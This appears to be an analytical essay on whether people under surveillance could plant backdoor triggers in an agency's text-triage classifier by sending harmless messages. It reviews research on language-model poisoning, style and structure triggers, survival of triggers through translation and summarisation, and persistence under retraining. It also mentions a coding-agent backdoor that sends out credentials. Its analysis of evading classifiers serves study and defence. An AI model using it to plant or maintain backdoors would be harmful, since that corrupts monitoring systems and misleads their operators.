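| Style | Ordinary training objective | Changed objective |
|---|---|---|
| Biblical English | 50.5% | 96.0% |
| Poetry | 10.5% | 73.5% |
| Shakespeare | 11.0% | 94.0% |
| Informal | 8.0% | 90.5% |
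| Legal | 2.0% | 63.0% |
| Step-by-step | 1.5% | 94.0% |

A surveillance target can't change the training objective, so the results with the ordinary objective are more relevant. They were higher on the three other models, at 58% to 92.5%. But even these results don't carry over directly to triage, where a classifier only has to produce a label. The tested backdoor had to add a web link to a long reply, and Wei and colleagues explain that training gives such a short addition little weight.

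The attackers' powers compare with a surveillance target's as follows:

| Attacker | Chooses the labels or answers? | Further access |
|---|---|---|
| You and Lowd | No | Clean training data and type of model |
| Liu and colleagues | Yes | None to the model or its training |
| Wei and colleagues, fine-tuning | Yes | The model and its training |
| Wei and colleagues, hidden instructions | Yes, through the instructions | The model's configuration |
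| Surveillance target | No | None |

### Keeping up a style

In all of these experiments, a language model followed the same stylistic instruction for each text. People are less consistent. They write differently to their mothers than to their employers, and a tired or frightened person may drop a style. Twenty people who wanted to share a style would all have to use it in hundreds of ordinary messages and in the message they wanted to hide.

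In the toy example, having all eight habits multiplies the odds that a message is "of no interest" by 26, while having only five multiplies them by about 7.6. If the rest of the message gives odds of 10 to 1 that it is of interest, the probability that it is of interest falls to 28% with all eight habits and 57% with five. A classifier with a 50% threshold would pass over the first message and flag the second. A fixed phrase is easier to get right because the writer only has to remember to include it.

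A person's natural style takes no effort to maintain, but it also appears in their sensitive messages. As with a code word, a natural style would push the model towards "of no interest" only if the person's messages were harmless more often than the other messages in the training set. That may not be true of someone an agency has chosen to monitor.

### Other people who write the same way

A common style makes a weak trigger, just as a common word or sentence structure does. Internet slang worked well as a trigger in film reviews, but it is common in text messages. Suppose the group's 200 harmless messages in the smaller toy training set are all in slang. If 30% of everyone else's messages also contain slang, whatever their label, slang favours "of no interest" by a factor of only 1.05. Religious language could also be a weak trigger in communities where people use it in everyday messages.

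If the classifier learns a common style as its trigger, it will misjudge other people's messages too. Wei and colleagues tested their fine-tuned models on support tickets they had not rewritten. On Llama-3.1-8B, the backdoor for legal style activated on 73.5% of these tickets, compared with 11% to 16.5% on the other three models. Perhaps many of the tickets were formal requests that resembled legal language. The backdoor for biblical English, which hardly anyone uses in a support ticket, activated on at most 2.5%.

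A backdoor like the one for legal style, as with a regional dialect, could make an agency miss messages from unrelated targets. With the opposite label, it could flag uninvolved people such as lawyers. A rarer style would avoid most of these errors, but analysts would notice it more easily. Even the single biblical attribute, which was subtler than the full style, stood out to You and Lowd's readers more than half the time.

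### A style can identify its writer

Authorship attribution, the use of writing habits to work out who wrote a text, poses a particular risk to anyone who adopts a distinctive style. If a style is regular enough for a triage classifier to learn, an attribution model can learn it too. The agency could label the training data with the phone number or account that sent each message, so it wouldn't need analysts to label it.

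A style meant to hide the content of messages could reveal who sent them, and this risk is greatest when someone changes phones. An agency loses the link between the old number and the new one, but may recover it if messages from both have the same unusual style.

The two kinds of research already share tools. Some of You and Lowd's attributes came from LISA, a set of 768 stylistic descriptions that other researchers developed to help identify characteristics of authors. You and Lowd note that LISA misidentifies some styles and contains spurious correlations, so naming a suspect based on its output would be risky. A single short text also reveals little about its writer. The clean model that sorted blog posts by age group got about 45% of them wrong, when guessing would have got 67% wrong. Identifying an author is a different task from predicting age, but an attribution model would also have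 little evidence in one text message and much more in several hundred.

The studies of style triggers did not measure how accurately their styles would identify a writer, and accuracy on film reviews or blogs might not carry over to intercepted chat. Even a low error rate can produce many false matches. Suppose, for illustration, that an attribution model recognises 90% of a group's accounts and wrongly matches 0.1% of all others. If the group has 20 accounts among a million, the model finds 18 of them and wrongly matches about 1,000 others, so fewer than 2% of its matches are correct. If the agency can first narrow the search to 500 accounts that include all 20, for instance those in contact with the group's known associates, the model still finds 18, with less than one false match expected.

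Collecting more text may not correct a false match. An uninvolved person may match because they share the group's dialect, age or profession, and their next hundred messages will probably match for the same reason. The agency would need evidence other than style to clear that person.

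## Does a trigger survive transcription, translation and paraphrase?

Most experiments on text backdoors train the classifier on the original text, but an agency may train on a call transcript, a translation, a cleaned-up version or a summary. Nobody appears to have published a test of triggers in a real interception pipeline or in speech transcripts. The nearest evidence comes from studies that paraphrase or translate texts to destroy a trigger.

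### Consistency matters more than wording

A trigger can still work after processing changes its wording. If an agency translates every message, both for training and in use, its classifier receives only the translations. It can still learn the trigger if the translation software renders the trigger the same way each time and rarely produces that rendering from other people's messages.

Suppose the 200 harmless messages in the smaller toy training set contain an Arabic phrase that the software always translates as "bring the ladder". The translated phrase then favours "of no interest" by a factor of 22 in naive Bayes, as before. If the software writes "take the ladder with you" half the time, each version appears in only 100 messages and favours that label by a factor of about 11. But the word "ladder" still appears in all 200, so the classifier could learn that word instead if few other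 people mention ladders.

If the software instead loses the phrase entirely in half the messages, the factor is again about 11, but a later message about an attack also has an even chance of losing the phrase. If it does, its probability of being of interest stays at 91% and an analyst sees it.

### Transcription and cleaning

The effect of transcription on a trigger can only be inferred. Speech recognition software mostly outputs words it has learned, so a rare string such as "cf" would probably be transcribed as various similar-sounding words. A phrase made of ordinary words is more likely to survive, but the longer the phrase, the more likely it is to contain an error. If the software gets one word in ten wrong and the errors are independent, a three-word phrase survives intact 73% of the time and a 15-word sentence only 21% of the time. A classifier might still recognise a sentence with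 one wrong word.

Word order should mostly survive transcription, and a speaker's vocabulary and sentence length would also carry over. Commas and full stops are less reliable because the software has to infer where they belong. Habits of spelling, capitalization and emoji use don't exist in a phone call.

Normalisation puts text into a standard form, for instance by correcting spelling, expanding abbreviations and removing emoji. The closest measurement of its effect on triggers is in *Backdoor Attacks on Dense Retrieval via Public and Unintentional Triggers* (2024), which used grammatical errors as triggers in a system that finds passages to answer a query. When ChatGPT rewrote the queries, it corrected the errors, and the attack succeeded no more often than on clean queries. A rare string that looks like a typing error would presumably disappear in the same way, but a correctly spelled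 phrase or a subordinate clause contains no error to correct.

Simple cleaning may do little against a trigger based on style. For example, Liu and colleagues' emotional trigger mostly still worked after they removed its outward signs.

Normalisation can even strengthen a phrase. If the group misspells "bring the ladder" in 50 of its 200 messages, a classifier that treats each spelling as a different phrase gives the correct spelling a factor of about 17. Correcting the misspellings first raises that factor to 22.

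### Translation into Chinese and back

Qi and colleagues tested two kinds of rewriting against their subordinate-clause trigger, and against two triggers that they inserted into the text. In the first test, Google Translate turned each test sentence into Chinese and back into English. In the other, SCPN, the software that had produced the subordinate clauses, rewrote each sentence to fit the commonest template, a noun phrase followed by a verb phrase. These are the attack success rates for BERT on film reviews:

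| Trigger | Unprocessed | Via Chinese | Common template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 100% | 49.9% | 58.3% |
| Fixed sentence | 100% | 53.8% | 66.4% |
| Sentence structure | 98.2% | 91.6% | 62.0% |

Translation halved the effect of the inserted triggers but barely affected the structure. Chinese may suit this structure because Chinese speakers also usually put a "when" or "if" clause before the main clause. Translation into another language might rearrange the sentence. *destroR* (2025), a study of classifiers for Bangla text, reports that machine translation often does not preserve sentence structure, and uses the resulting paraphrases to try to fool the classifiers.

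Shen and colleagues showed that SCPN's rewriting damaged many sentences enough to mislead even a clean model, so the 91.6% also overstates how much of the trigger survived. Translation can't restore a lost meaning, so many of those errors would remain even if translation had removed the structure. The 62.0% has the same problem, since SCPN had by then rewritten each sentence twice.

Translation lowered the poisoned models' clean accuracy by 6 to 10 percentage points, and the common template lowered it by 9 to 12. Qi and colleagues considered these losses too large for practical use. An agency whose analysts don't read the original language may have to translate anyway and accept the loss.

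In these tests, the researchers processed only the test sentences. The classifier had learned its triggers from unprocessed text, so any change in wording could stop a trigger from matching. An agency that trains its classifier on translations would not have this mismatch between training and test text.

### Translating the training data as well

Gupta and Krishna came closer to an agency's situation by translating the training data into French and back, as well as the test data. Their trigger was a rare string. The table shows the results for their stronger clean-label attack, which uses correctly labelled examples that a model misreads:

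| Dataset | Success before | Success after | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 100% | 35.8% | 95.3% | 89.9% |
| MNLI (inference) | 100% | 11.4% | 84.3% | 83.2% |
| Enron (spam) | 99.9% | 24.6% | 99.4% | 96.0% |

The success rate of the plain clean-label attack, which is closer to what a surveillance target could do, fell to 35.2% on SST-2 and 13.4% on MNLI. This test was not run on Enron. Label flipping gave almost the same figures on SST-2 and MNLI, 35.3% and 11.3%, so how the examples got their labels mattered much less than whether the translation removed the string.

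Some of the remaining successes are ordinary classifier errors. On MNLI the classifier got about 17% of clean examples wrong, so the 11.4% may contain little or no backdoor effect. On SST-2 it got about 10% wrong, which suggests that the string still worked in roughly a quarter of the test sentences, possibly because translation software copies strings it doesn't recognise into its output.

Translating only the test data was less effective, and the stronger attack still succeeded 41.6% of the time on SST-2 and 22.3% on MNLI. Clean accuracy was also lower than when Gupta and Krishna translated both the training and test data, probably because the classifier had not been trained on the translator's wording.

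These figures can't be applied directly to "bring the ladder", because the software was supposed to remove a meaningless string, while a good translation keeps a phrase that belongs to the message. Gupta and Krishna warn that a faithful paraphraser isn't always available for languages with little training data. An agency may well be intercepting messages in such a language, and a poor translation could lose both the trigger and the meaning the agency needs.

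Neither team tested a style trigger. Translation would probably remove slang spellings and archaic words, which have no fixed equivalent in another language. A hostile or formal tone might survive because it is closer to the meaning of a message.

### Summaries

*Reformulation is All You Need* (Jiang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) compares paraphrasing, summarising and back-translation as ways to clean a classifier's input. They report that summarising consistently worked best, while back-translation struggled with structural triggers in longer texts. This agrees with the result for the subordinate clause. They also trained small local models to do the rewriting for users who can't send confidential text to a commercial service, which presumably includes anyone processing intercepts.

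A summary drops whatever seems unimportant, so it should remove a string inserted into a finished text. It would also replace much of the writer's sentence structure and style with the software's own. A phrase that is part of the message's content can survive. If a harmless message is about fetching a ladder, an accurate summary mentions the ladder, and the classifier can still learn to associate the word with harmless messages. But in a long message about an attack, the ladder may be a minor detail that the summary leaves out, so the association could form in training and then fail in the message that the group wants to hide. Most text messages are too short to need summarising, but an agency might summarise a whole conversation.

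*Probe before You Talk* (2025) points out that paraphrasing as a defence relies on removing the trigger while preserving the meaning of normal text. This is a reasonable assumption for a trigger like "cf", but much less so for ordinary words used in their ordinary sense.

### Machine rewriting as a trigger

Rewriting software also has habits of its own, and a classifier can learn them. Li, Yang and colleagues, in *ChatGPT as an Attack Tool*, used no particular word, structure or style as their trigger. They had ChatGPT rewrite texts in other words and gave the rewrites the target label. In other versions of the attack, they used a summariser or a model that translated each text into another language and back. The table gives success rates for BERT, with the averages taken over five datasets:

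| Rewriting method | Film-review sentences | Average |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 90.2% | 97.4% |
| Summariser | 90.5% | 96.9% |
| Translation and back | 80.8% | 93.3% |

The attack worked less well on film-review sentences, which average 19 words, than on long reviews. A short text gives the software less room to leave traces, and most text messages are even shorter.

However, this attack flipped labels and poisoned about 15% of the training data. Rewriting in no particular style hardly worked as a trigger in You and Lowd's experiment, which used correct labels and less poisoning. The models also differed, but the gap suggests that traces of rewriting are a weak trigger when the labels are correct. Some of Li and colleagues' success may also come from damaged text. For example, their summariser turned a complaint about fake silver into "It was not to be. Not like it was."

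A surveillance target gains little from this possibility because the agency's translator leaves its characteristic wording in everybody's messages, both harmless ones and those of interest. In naive Bayes, a feature that every message contains has a factor of 1, so it favours neither label. The target also can't choose the agency's software. He could run his messages through a rewriting tool before sending them, but the agency's translator would replace much of that tool's wording.

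The agency could create such a shortcut by accident, though. Suppose it switches to new translation software halfway through collecting its 10,000 training messages. The first 5,000 include 800 messages of interest, and the second 5,000 include only 200. Patterns typical of the new software then occur in 53% of the harmless messages and 20% of those of interest, so they are evidence for "of no interest" by a factor of about 2.7. Every message the agency translates from then on would be slightly more likely to be classified as of no interest, whoever wrote it. Retranslating the old messages with the new software would remove the difference.

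### Triggers that cross between languages

Some classifiers read several languages without translation. An association that such a model learns from messages in one language may affect how it classifies messages in another.

Beniwal, Panda and Singh (2025), in *Char-mander Use mBackdoor!*, tested this on classifying texts by toxicity, a task fairly close to triage. They inserted the string "cf" into neutral texts in one language and labelled them toxic, which corresponds to a false alarm. The poisoning rate was 3.3%. They then put the same string into texts in six languages: English, Spanish, German, Italian, Hindi and Portuguese.

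Their reported averages are 71.6% for Gemma-7B, 18.4% for Llama-3.1-8B and 13.5% for Aya-8B. These averages include tests in the poisoned language itself, which makes the transfer look stronger than it was. Separating the two gives:

| Model | Same language | Other languages |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 98% | 66% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56% | 11% |
| Aya-8B | 75% | 1% |

The backdoor therefore often crossed between languages on Gemma but rarely on Aya. Even on Gemma, the result depended on which language was poisoned. After poisoning in English, the trigger worked at least 83% of the time in every other language, but after poisoning in Hindi it worked less than 2% of the time outside Hindi. Beniwal and colleagues attribute the differences to the models' design and to how much of each language was in their original training data. An agency could learn little about one model or pair of languages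 by testing another.

A trigger can also work after translation. In *TuBA*, He, Wang and colleagues (2024) used the sentence "I like this topic" as the trigger and translated it into each test language. They fine-tuned BLOOM, a multilingual language model, on instructions in 12 languages and poisoned a fifth of the examples in one or two of them to plant a hateful reply. When they poisoned Portuguese and Vietnamese, the hateful reply appeared in 71.3% of tests on average across the languages. For GPT-4o, a more capable model, they report an average of 99% across 26 languages.

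This experiment is a poor match for triage because the attacker wrote the replies as well as the instructions. But it shows that a model can connect a sentence with its translations, so a group's phrase in Arabic might affect how a multilingual classifier treats the same phrase in Hebrew. If the agency translated both into English first, they might become the same phrase, and the classifier would count them together.

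The language of a message can itself be a trigger. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes BadLingual, an attack in which a model misbehaves only when it receives text in a chosen language, such as German. Translating all messages into one language would remove that trigger, except for any traces of the original language left in the translation.

### Mixed languages and dialects

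Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2024) used a fixed sequence of languages as the trigger in *CL-Attack*. A poisoned text began in Chinese, continued in English and ended in German. They poisoned 5% of 4,000 training examples and gave the poisoned ones the target label. The attack succeeded 100% of the time on Llama-3-8B in two classification tasks and a question-answering task.

They then translated the mixed texts in both the training and test data into a single language. This reduced the attack's success rate to between 33% and 35.5% and hardly changed performance on clean data. On the question-answering task, the model still gave the attacker's chosen answer 33% of the time. Ordinary error is unlikely to explain this, so something in the translated texts must have continued to act as a trigger.

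Zheng and colleagues suggest that word use differs between translated and original text, and that an attacker could exploit this difference. In their design, the defence translated only mixed-language texts, so the translator's habits appeared mainly in poisoned examples, which made the difference especially easy for the model to learn. An agency would create a similar difference if it translated only some messages, for instance because its analysts read one of the languages.

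People who mix languages in text messages rarely follow a fixed order. They may switch mid-sentence or borrow a single word. The attack never succeeded when Zheng and colleagues replaced or removed one of the three languages or changed their order. A group's natural mixture would probably be too irregular to work as this kind of trigger, although particular borrowed words could still recur.

Published work has paid more attention to bias against dialects than to dialect as a trigger. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) examines whether a small amount of poisoned data makes such bias worse. Translation could help people who write in a dialect by turning their messages into the same standard language as everyone else's, which gives a classifier less chance to use the dialect as a shortcut. But if the software consistently mistranslates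 certain dialect words in the same way, the errors become a new feature that marks messages from that community. A classifier could learn to flag or ignore messages with that feature, and an analyst who reads only the translations might never notice that it comes from a dialect.

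## How long does a trigger last when the classifier is retrained?

A trigger lasts as long as the agency keeps training on the messages that taught it, or until later training overwrites it. An agency can retrain in four ways:

- It trains a new classifier from scratch on an archive that still holds the poisoned messages. The classifier has the same reason to learn the trigger as before.
- It trains the old classifier further on new messages only. The trigger tends to fade, but experiments disagree widely about how much.
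- It trains the old classifier further on new messages mixed with some old ones, which researchers call replay. The trigger probably survives if some of the old messages contain it.
- It replaces the classifier with a general language model that has never trained on the intercepts. The trigger disappears, although the agency can bring it back.

Researchers measure backdoor persistence, the share of the attack success rate that remains after later training. If a trigger works 80% of the time before that training and 20% afterwards, its persistence is 25%. Most persistence experiments test further training on clean data, and the attacker has usually trained the model before the victim receives it. A surveillance target can't do that, so the results apply only partly to triggers planted in text messages.

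### Training from scratch on a growing archive

Discarding the old model removes the trigger, but the new model learns it again from the same archived messages and labels. Whether the agency starts from random parameters or from a public model such as BERT makes little difference, because the trigger comes from the archive.

The archive also grows, so the poisoned messages become a smaller share of it. Suppose it holds 6,920 labelled messages, as many as the film-review training set in several of the experiments, and one group wrote "bring the ladder" in 346 of them, all harmless. The agency then adds equally large batches in which the group has no messages:

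| Batches added | Messages | Poisoning rate | Factor if only the group uses the phrase | Factor if others use it too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6,920 | 5% | 39 | 39 |
| 1 | 13,840 | 2.5% | 39 | 20 |
| 2 | 20,760 | 1.7% | 39 | 14 |
| 3 | 27,680 | 1.25% | 39 | 10 |

The last two columns show how strongly the phrase counts towards "of no interest" in naive Bayes if nine messages in ten are harmless. In the last column, each new batch includes ten messages from other people that contain the phrase, nine of them harmless and one of interest.

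The phrase loses its influence when other people use it, mainly because it then appears in messages of interest. Growth of the archive alone doesn't weaken it here. The phrase becomes rarer among harmless messages, but its absence from more messages of interest is stronger evidence that a message containing it is harmless, and the two effects cancel out.

A neural classifier may behave differently. Souly and colleagues found that success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share, but their attacker also wrote the answers. Qi and colleagues varied the poisoning rate for their sentence-structure trigger and found that success rose at first, then fluctuated or fell at very high rates. They kept the training set the same size, so the number of poisoned examples changed along with their share, whereas a growing archive changes only the share.

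Dilution matters more if the agency trains on a random sample of fixed size. A sample of 6,920 messages would contain all 346 poisoned ones at first, but only about 173 after one added batch and 87 after three. Some triggers would still work with so few examples. In You and colleagues' film-review experiments, about 70 poisoned sentences were enough to make the biblical English trigger work, but not the subordinate clause trigger.

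### Retention limits

Deleting old messages removes poisoned examples from the archive. According to Just Security, US agencies are expected under the rules to delete, after five years, most information about Americans collected through foreign intelligence surveillance. That limit might not cover a foreign target's messages. An agency can also keep information longer if a senior official determines in writing that it serves an authorised foreign intelligence requirement.

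Suppose an agency applied a five-year limit to its whole training archive. If the group had spread the smaller toy set's 200 harmless "bring the ladder" messages evenly over five years and then stopped, 40 would expire each year. If other messages replaced them, the factor would fall from 22 to 18 after one year and to about 5 after four. After five years, none of the 200 would remain.

The exceptions to the five-year deadline could keep a poisoned message in the archive indefinitely. An official would normally struggle to justify keeping a message marked "of no interest", but Just Security warns that language models can produce justifications faster than any human workforce. It also warns that analysts may mark more material as potentially valuable because a model might find connections in it. Far less data would then be subject to the deadline.

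The NSA kept its recordings of calls in the Bahamas for 30 days. If an agency retrained its classifier from scratch using only transcripts of calls from such a window, a trigger would disappear within a month after the group stopped saying it. This assumes the agency deletes the labelled transcripts along with the recordings.

The Just Security article describes retention rules for stored information but doesn't discuss whether they also apply to models trained on it. If an agency deletes the messages that planted a trigger but keeps training the old classifier, the trigger may remain. An analyst who later searched the archive for the phrase would find nothing to explain why the classifier reacts to it.

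### Further training on new messages

Further training starts from the old model's parameters, including those that encode the trigger. New messages without the trigger don't contradict the association between the trigger and its label, but training on them can still weaken it by changing parameters it depends on. Researchers call this loss of earlier learning catastrophic forgetting.

In some experiments, retraining barely weakened the trigger. Kurita and colleagues compared simple poisoning with their full method, which also prepares the backdoor for later fine-tuning. When the attacker knew which film reviews the victim would use, both methods still worked 100% of the time after fine-tuning on clean reviews. When the attacker had to poison the model using a different collection of reviews, simple poisoning still worked 100% of the time with two collections but only 14.5% of the time with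 a third.

Backdoors also weakened when Kurita and colleagues changed the training settings. They raised the learning rate to 2.5 times its previous value, which made each update larger, and used 8 examples per update instead of 32. The success rate of simple poisoning fell from 100% to 39.5%, and that of the full method fell to 63.1%. The higher learning rate probably caused most of the drop, since smaller batches alone left the full method at 99.7%. These settings also lowered the accuracy of a model without a backdoor by two percentage points, so an agency might not choose them for ordinary retraining.

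A trigger based on sentence structure also survived fine-tuning on clean data. Qi and colleagues report that their subordinate-clause trigger still had success rates of 91.5% on film reviews, 99.0% on tweets and 99.5% on news. However, they had poisoned 30% of the original training data with flipped labels, and damaged rewrites again inflate the film-review figure.

Other experiments found much more forgetting. Kandpal, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Attacks for In-Context Learning with Language Models*, planted a one-word trigger in GPT-Neo, a language model with 2.7 billion parameters, which then classified film reviews from a few examples in its prompt. The trigger worked 97% of the time. They then trained the model further on ordinary text:

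| Further training | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 93% |
| Web pages | 13% | 86% |
| Books | 6% | 87% |
| Wikipedia articles | 37% | 73% |
| Model that never had a backdoor | 6% | 83% |

As few as 500 updates were enough to weaken the trigger, however long the attacker had trained the backdoor. But the model also lost most of the ability to classify reviews that it had gained from the attacker's training. After retraining on the Wikipedia articles, it was less accurate than a model that had never had a backdoor, so ordinary errors may account for part of the 37%. An agency would retrain on labelled messages to keep its classifier accurate at triage, and this might also preserve more of the trigger.

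The same trigger can fare very differently on different models. Cui, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, trained small language models to refuse to answer when a film review contained the trigger. They fine-tuned the models first on clean film reviews, and then on programming and mathematics mixed with more clean reviews. These are the success rates on two of the models:

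| Model | Trigger | Before | After clean reviews | After code and mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Rare words | 46% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Optimised for initial success | 100% | 4% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Optimised for persistence | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Rare words | 87% | 4% | 2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Optimised for initial success | 100% | 77% | 29% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Optimised for persistence | 100% | 100% | 100% |

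Cui and colleagues put the loss of effectiveness for ordinary backdoors at 50% to 70%, but their detailed results range from almost no loss to a complete one. On a third, half-billion-parameter model, rare-word triggers still worked 70% of the time after retraining on clean reviews. A backdoor made by editing the parameters directly stayed close to its initial success rate of about 50% on both models in the table. The trigger optimised for persistence kept at least 99% of its effect on all three models.

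*Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest of these experiments, on coding agents, which are language models that edit and run software. A trigger in a code comment made the agent send a file of credentials to the attacker. After 3,000 updates on clean tasks, the attack's success rate had fallen from 100% to between 7% and 20% on three models.

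Zhan and colleagues then used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks. In their main test, this left the remaining backdoor almost unchanged. In a second test, the success rate on the largest model rose from 6% to 12%, but that is only six more cases in 100. An agency therefore can't assume that another round of training will remove a weakened trigger.

### Why the results differ

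One reason for the difference may be the answer that the trigger produces. In Cui and colleagues' experiments, the trigger had to make the models refuse to answer, and training on clean reviews worked directly against this by training them to reply "positive" or "negative" every time. In Kurita and colleagues' and Qi and colleagues' experiments, the trigger produced an ordinary label that also appeared in the clean data. The label "of no interest" is ordinary too, and probably the most common one in triage, so training on clean messages would not make a classifier avoid it.

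The studies also differ in how much later training they used. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) tested for natural forgetting by training a Llama-3.1-8B model with eight backdoors on more than 20,000 clean passages (20 updates of 1,024 each). All eight backdoors survived. Kandpal and colleagues used 500 updates, but their models, backdoors and training settings were also different.

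Kurita, Cui, Zhan and their co-authors all explain persistence partly by whether the clean data and the backdoor push the parameters in compatible directions. A loss measures how far a model's answers are from the desired ones, and its gradient is the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises the loss fastest. Let *L*<sub>b</sub> be the backdoor's loss, which is low when the trigger works, and *g*<sub>b</sub> its gradient. Let *g*<sub>c</sub> be the gradient of the loss on clean data. An update moves the parameters θ against *g*<sub>c</sub>, with a learning rate of η:

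*L*<sub>b</sub>(θ − η*g*<sub>c</sub>) ≈ *L*<sub>b</sub>(θ) − η(*g*<sub>b</sub> · *g*<sub>c</sub>)

If the gradients of the clean loss and the backdoor loss point in broadly the same direction, training on clean data also lowers the backdoor loss, which strengthens the trigger even though it doesn't appear in the data. If the gradients point in opposing directions, the same training weakens the trigger.

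Kurita and colleagues explain that fine-tuning hardly changes the numbers that represent a word if the word is absent from the new data, as rare words often are. "Bring the ladder" consists of ordinary words, so new messages about other ladders would change some of the parameters it relies on.

The formula describes one small update and can't predict the result of thousands. On a scale from −1 to 1, Cui and colleagues measured gradient agreement of 0.20 for an ordinary trigger and 0.60 for the one optimised for persistence. By the formula, clean training should have strengthened both at first, yet the ordinary trigger fell from 100% to 70%. The gradients change as the model does, so early agreement may not last.

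Zhan and colleagues found that a backdoor's initial strength also affects how well it survives clean fine-tuning. Among models with similar gradient agreement, the weakest backdoors worked only 23% of the time after fine-tuning, while the strongest worked up to 95% of the time. A surveillance target's trigger would probably start out weak, because correctly labelled messages teach the classifier a trigger less effectively than messages with flipped labels do.

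Zeng and colleagues found that a clean-label backdoor relied more on features that were already active on ordinary text, which might make such a trigger last longer. If an agency's later training preserved those features because triage needs them, it might preserve the trigger too. The persistence experiments don't show which effect is stronger, because their attackers didn't plant backdoors by writing correctly labelled messages.

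Cui and colleagues report persistence of more than 99%, but their attacker has the model and clean data for its task, uses both to choose the trigger, and trains the backdoor into the model before publishing it. Zhan and colleagues' attacker also refines the model before release, which raised the success rate after fine-tuning from 20% to 74% on one model. A target who only writes messages can't measure gradients or adjust parameters, so these results are more relevant to an agency that downloads a base model from someone it can't trust.

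### Replaying old examples

Developers use replay to stop a model from forgetting what it learned earlier. Cui and colleagues tested how this affects their persistent trigger by training Qwen2.5-1.5B on code and mathematics with and without clean film reviews:

| Further training | Attack success rate | Accuracy on film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Without film reviews | 67% | 81% |
| With film reviews | 100% | 88% |

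The replayed reviews helped preserve the trigger even though none of them contained it. Cui and colleagues had aligned the trigger with the task of classifying reviews, so updates that improved classification also tended to support the trigger. Freezing some of the parameters also kept the trigger's success rate at 100% and film-review accuracy at 95%, but the model solved only about 10% of the programming tasks, compared with 46% when all parameters could change.

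Clean replay helped ordinary triggers much less. In Cui and colleagues' table of two models, the training on code and mathematics included clean replay, and rare-word triggers still ended at 0% and 2%, although they had lost nearly all of their effect before that stage.

An experiment with images supports the same conclusion. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning* (Guo, Kumar and Tourani, 2024) tested a method that limits forgetting by training a model to reproduce its earlier outputs. Three ordinary backdoors still stopped working after two or three new tasks. The earlier outputs came from inputs without the trigger, so the model could reproduce them without retaining its response to the trigger.

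An agency that replays old messages when it retrains its classifier would probably draw them from its archive without knowing which ones are poisoned. If 200 of 10,000 archived messages contain "bring the ladder", a random sample of 1,000 would include about 20 of them, with their original labels, and the classifier would relearn the trigger in each round of training. Even a sample of 100 would have an 87% chance of containing at least one poisoned message.

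How the agency picks the sample could change these numbers considerably. If it favours messages that the classifier once got wrong, it may replay a disproportionate number of false alarms, the harmless messages that most effectively teach the classifier a trigger.

### Replacing the classifier with a general language model

A general language model that has never trained on the intercepts can't have learned the group's trigger from them. If an agency asks such a model to sort messages using only a description of the classes, the phrase "bring the ladder" should have no special effect. When Kandpal and colleagues tested a model without a backdoor, it gave the target answer in 6% of tests with the trigger, which is ordinary error.

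However, replacing the classifier exposes the agency to attack by whoever trained the new model. Kurita, Kandpal, Cui, Zhan and their co-authors all studied attackers who supply victims with a model that already contains a backdoor, and the agency would be in the same position as those victims.

The old trigger can return if the agency adapts the new model to its own work. If the agency fine-tuned the model on the archive, it would learn the trigger again from the poisoned messages, as in the first case. The damage could be worse if the agency instead used the old classifier's answers as labels, because the new model would then train on messages of interest that contain the trigger and are labeled as not of interest.

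Old messages could also affect a language model's classifications if they are used as examples in its prompt, since the model can pick up a pattern from a few examples without any change to its parameters. If the phrase appeared in several harmless messages among ten examples, the model might treat it as a sign of harmlessness for as long as those examples stayed in the prompt. The agency could remove this effect by choosing different examples.

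### How use wears a trigger down

A group that plants a trigger presumably wants to use it in a message of interest. If an analyst finds that message and labels it correctly, the label weakens the trigger at the next retraining.

In the toy set with 200 harmless uses of "bring the ladder", a few corrections have a large effect. The last column gives the probability that the classifier assigns to the earlier message about an attack, which stood at 91% without the phrase:

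| Corrected messages added | Factor towards "of no interest" | Probability of being "of interest" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22 | 31% |
| 1 | 11 | 47% |
| 2 | 7.5 | 57% |
| 5 | 3.7 | 73% |

Two corrections are enough to lift the message above a 50% threshold. The first halves the factor because the phrase has never appeared in a message of interest before.

Messages that contain the trigger are hard to find because the classifier doesn't flag them. If a group sends ten a year and analysts read a random 1% of unflagged messages, they will find one every ten years on average. Analysts are more likely to correct labels when a message contains so much other evidence that the classifier flags it despite the trigger, or after an arrest, when they may reread everything the suspect sent and correct many labels at once.

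Two experiments suggest that examples pairing the trigger with a normal output also weaken backdoors in language models. Bouger and colleagues added a trigger to about 1% of their clean passages and kept the normal continuations. Twenty updates, which included roughly 200 of these passages in total, removed that backdoor, while the same amount of training without the trigger had removed no backdoors. Kandpal and colleagues put the trigger into correctly labelled examples in the prompt, and the attack succeeded less often as more of the examples contained it. The effect appeared stronger in smaller models.

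Neither experiment used corrected intercepts, but both show that a model can lose an association much faster when it is trained on examples that contain the trigger without the planted response. An agency that knows the trigger can use this deliberately, but analysts can make their routine corrections without knowing it.

The effect of each correction depends on how the agency retrains the classifier. If it trains a new classifier from scratch, the training data includes both the five corrected messages and the 200 harmless ones. If it trains the old classifier further on new messages only, the five corrections may be the only messages with the phrase, with no harmless examples to counteract them.

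### A target that keeps sending harmless messages

A group could keep using the phrase in ordinary conversation after analysts had corrected some labels. In the toy example, undoing five corrections and bringing the factor back to 22 would take about 1,150 more harmless messages in the training set, or about 230 per correction.

Only labelled messages count towards that number. If the agency labels one message in 100, the group would have to send about 115,000, which would take one person more than six years at 50 a day. By then, the phrase would also appear in 12% of the training set, and analysts who had already found it in five messages of interest would have good reason to search for it.

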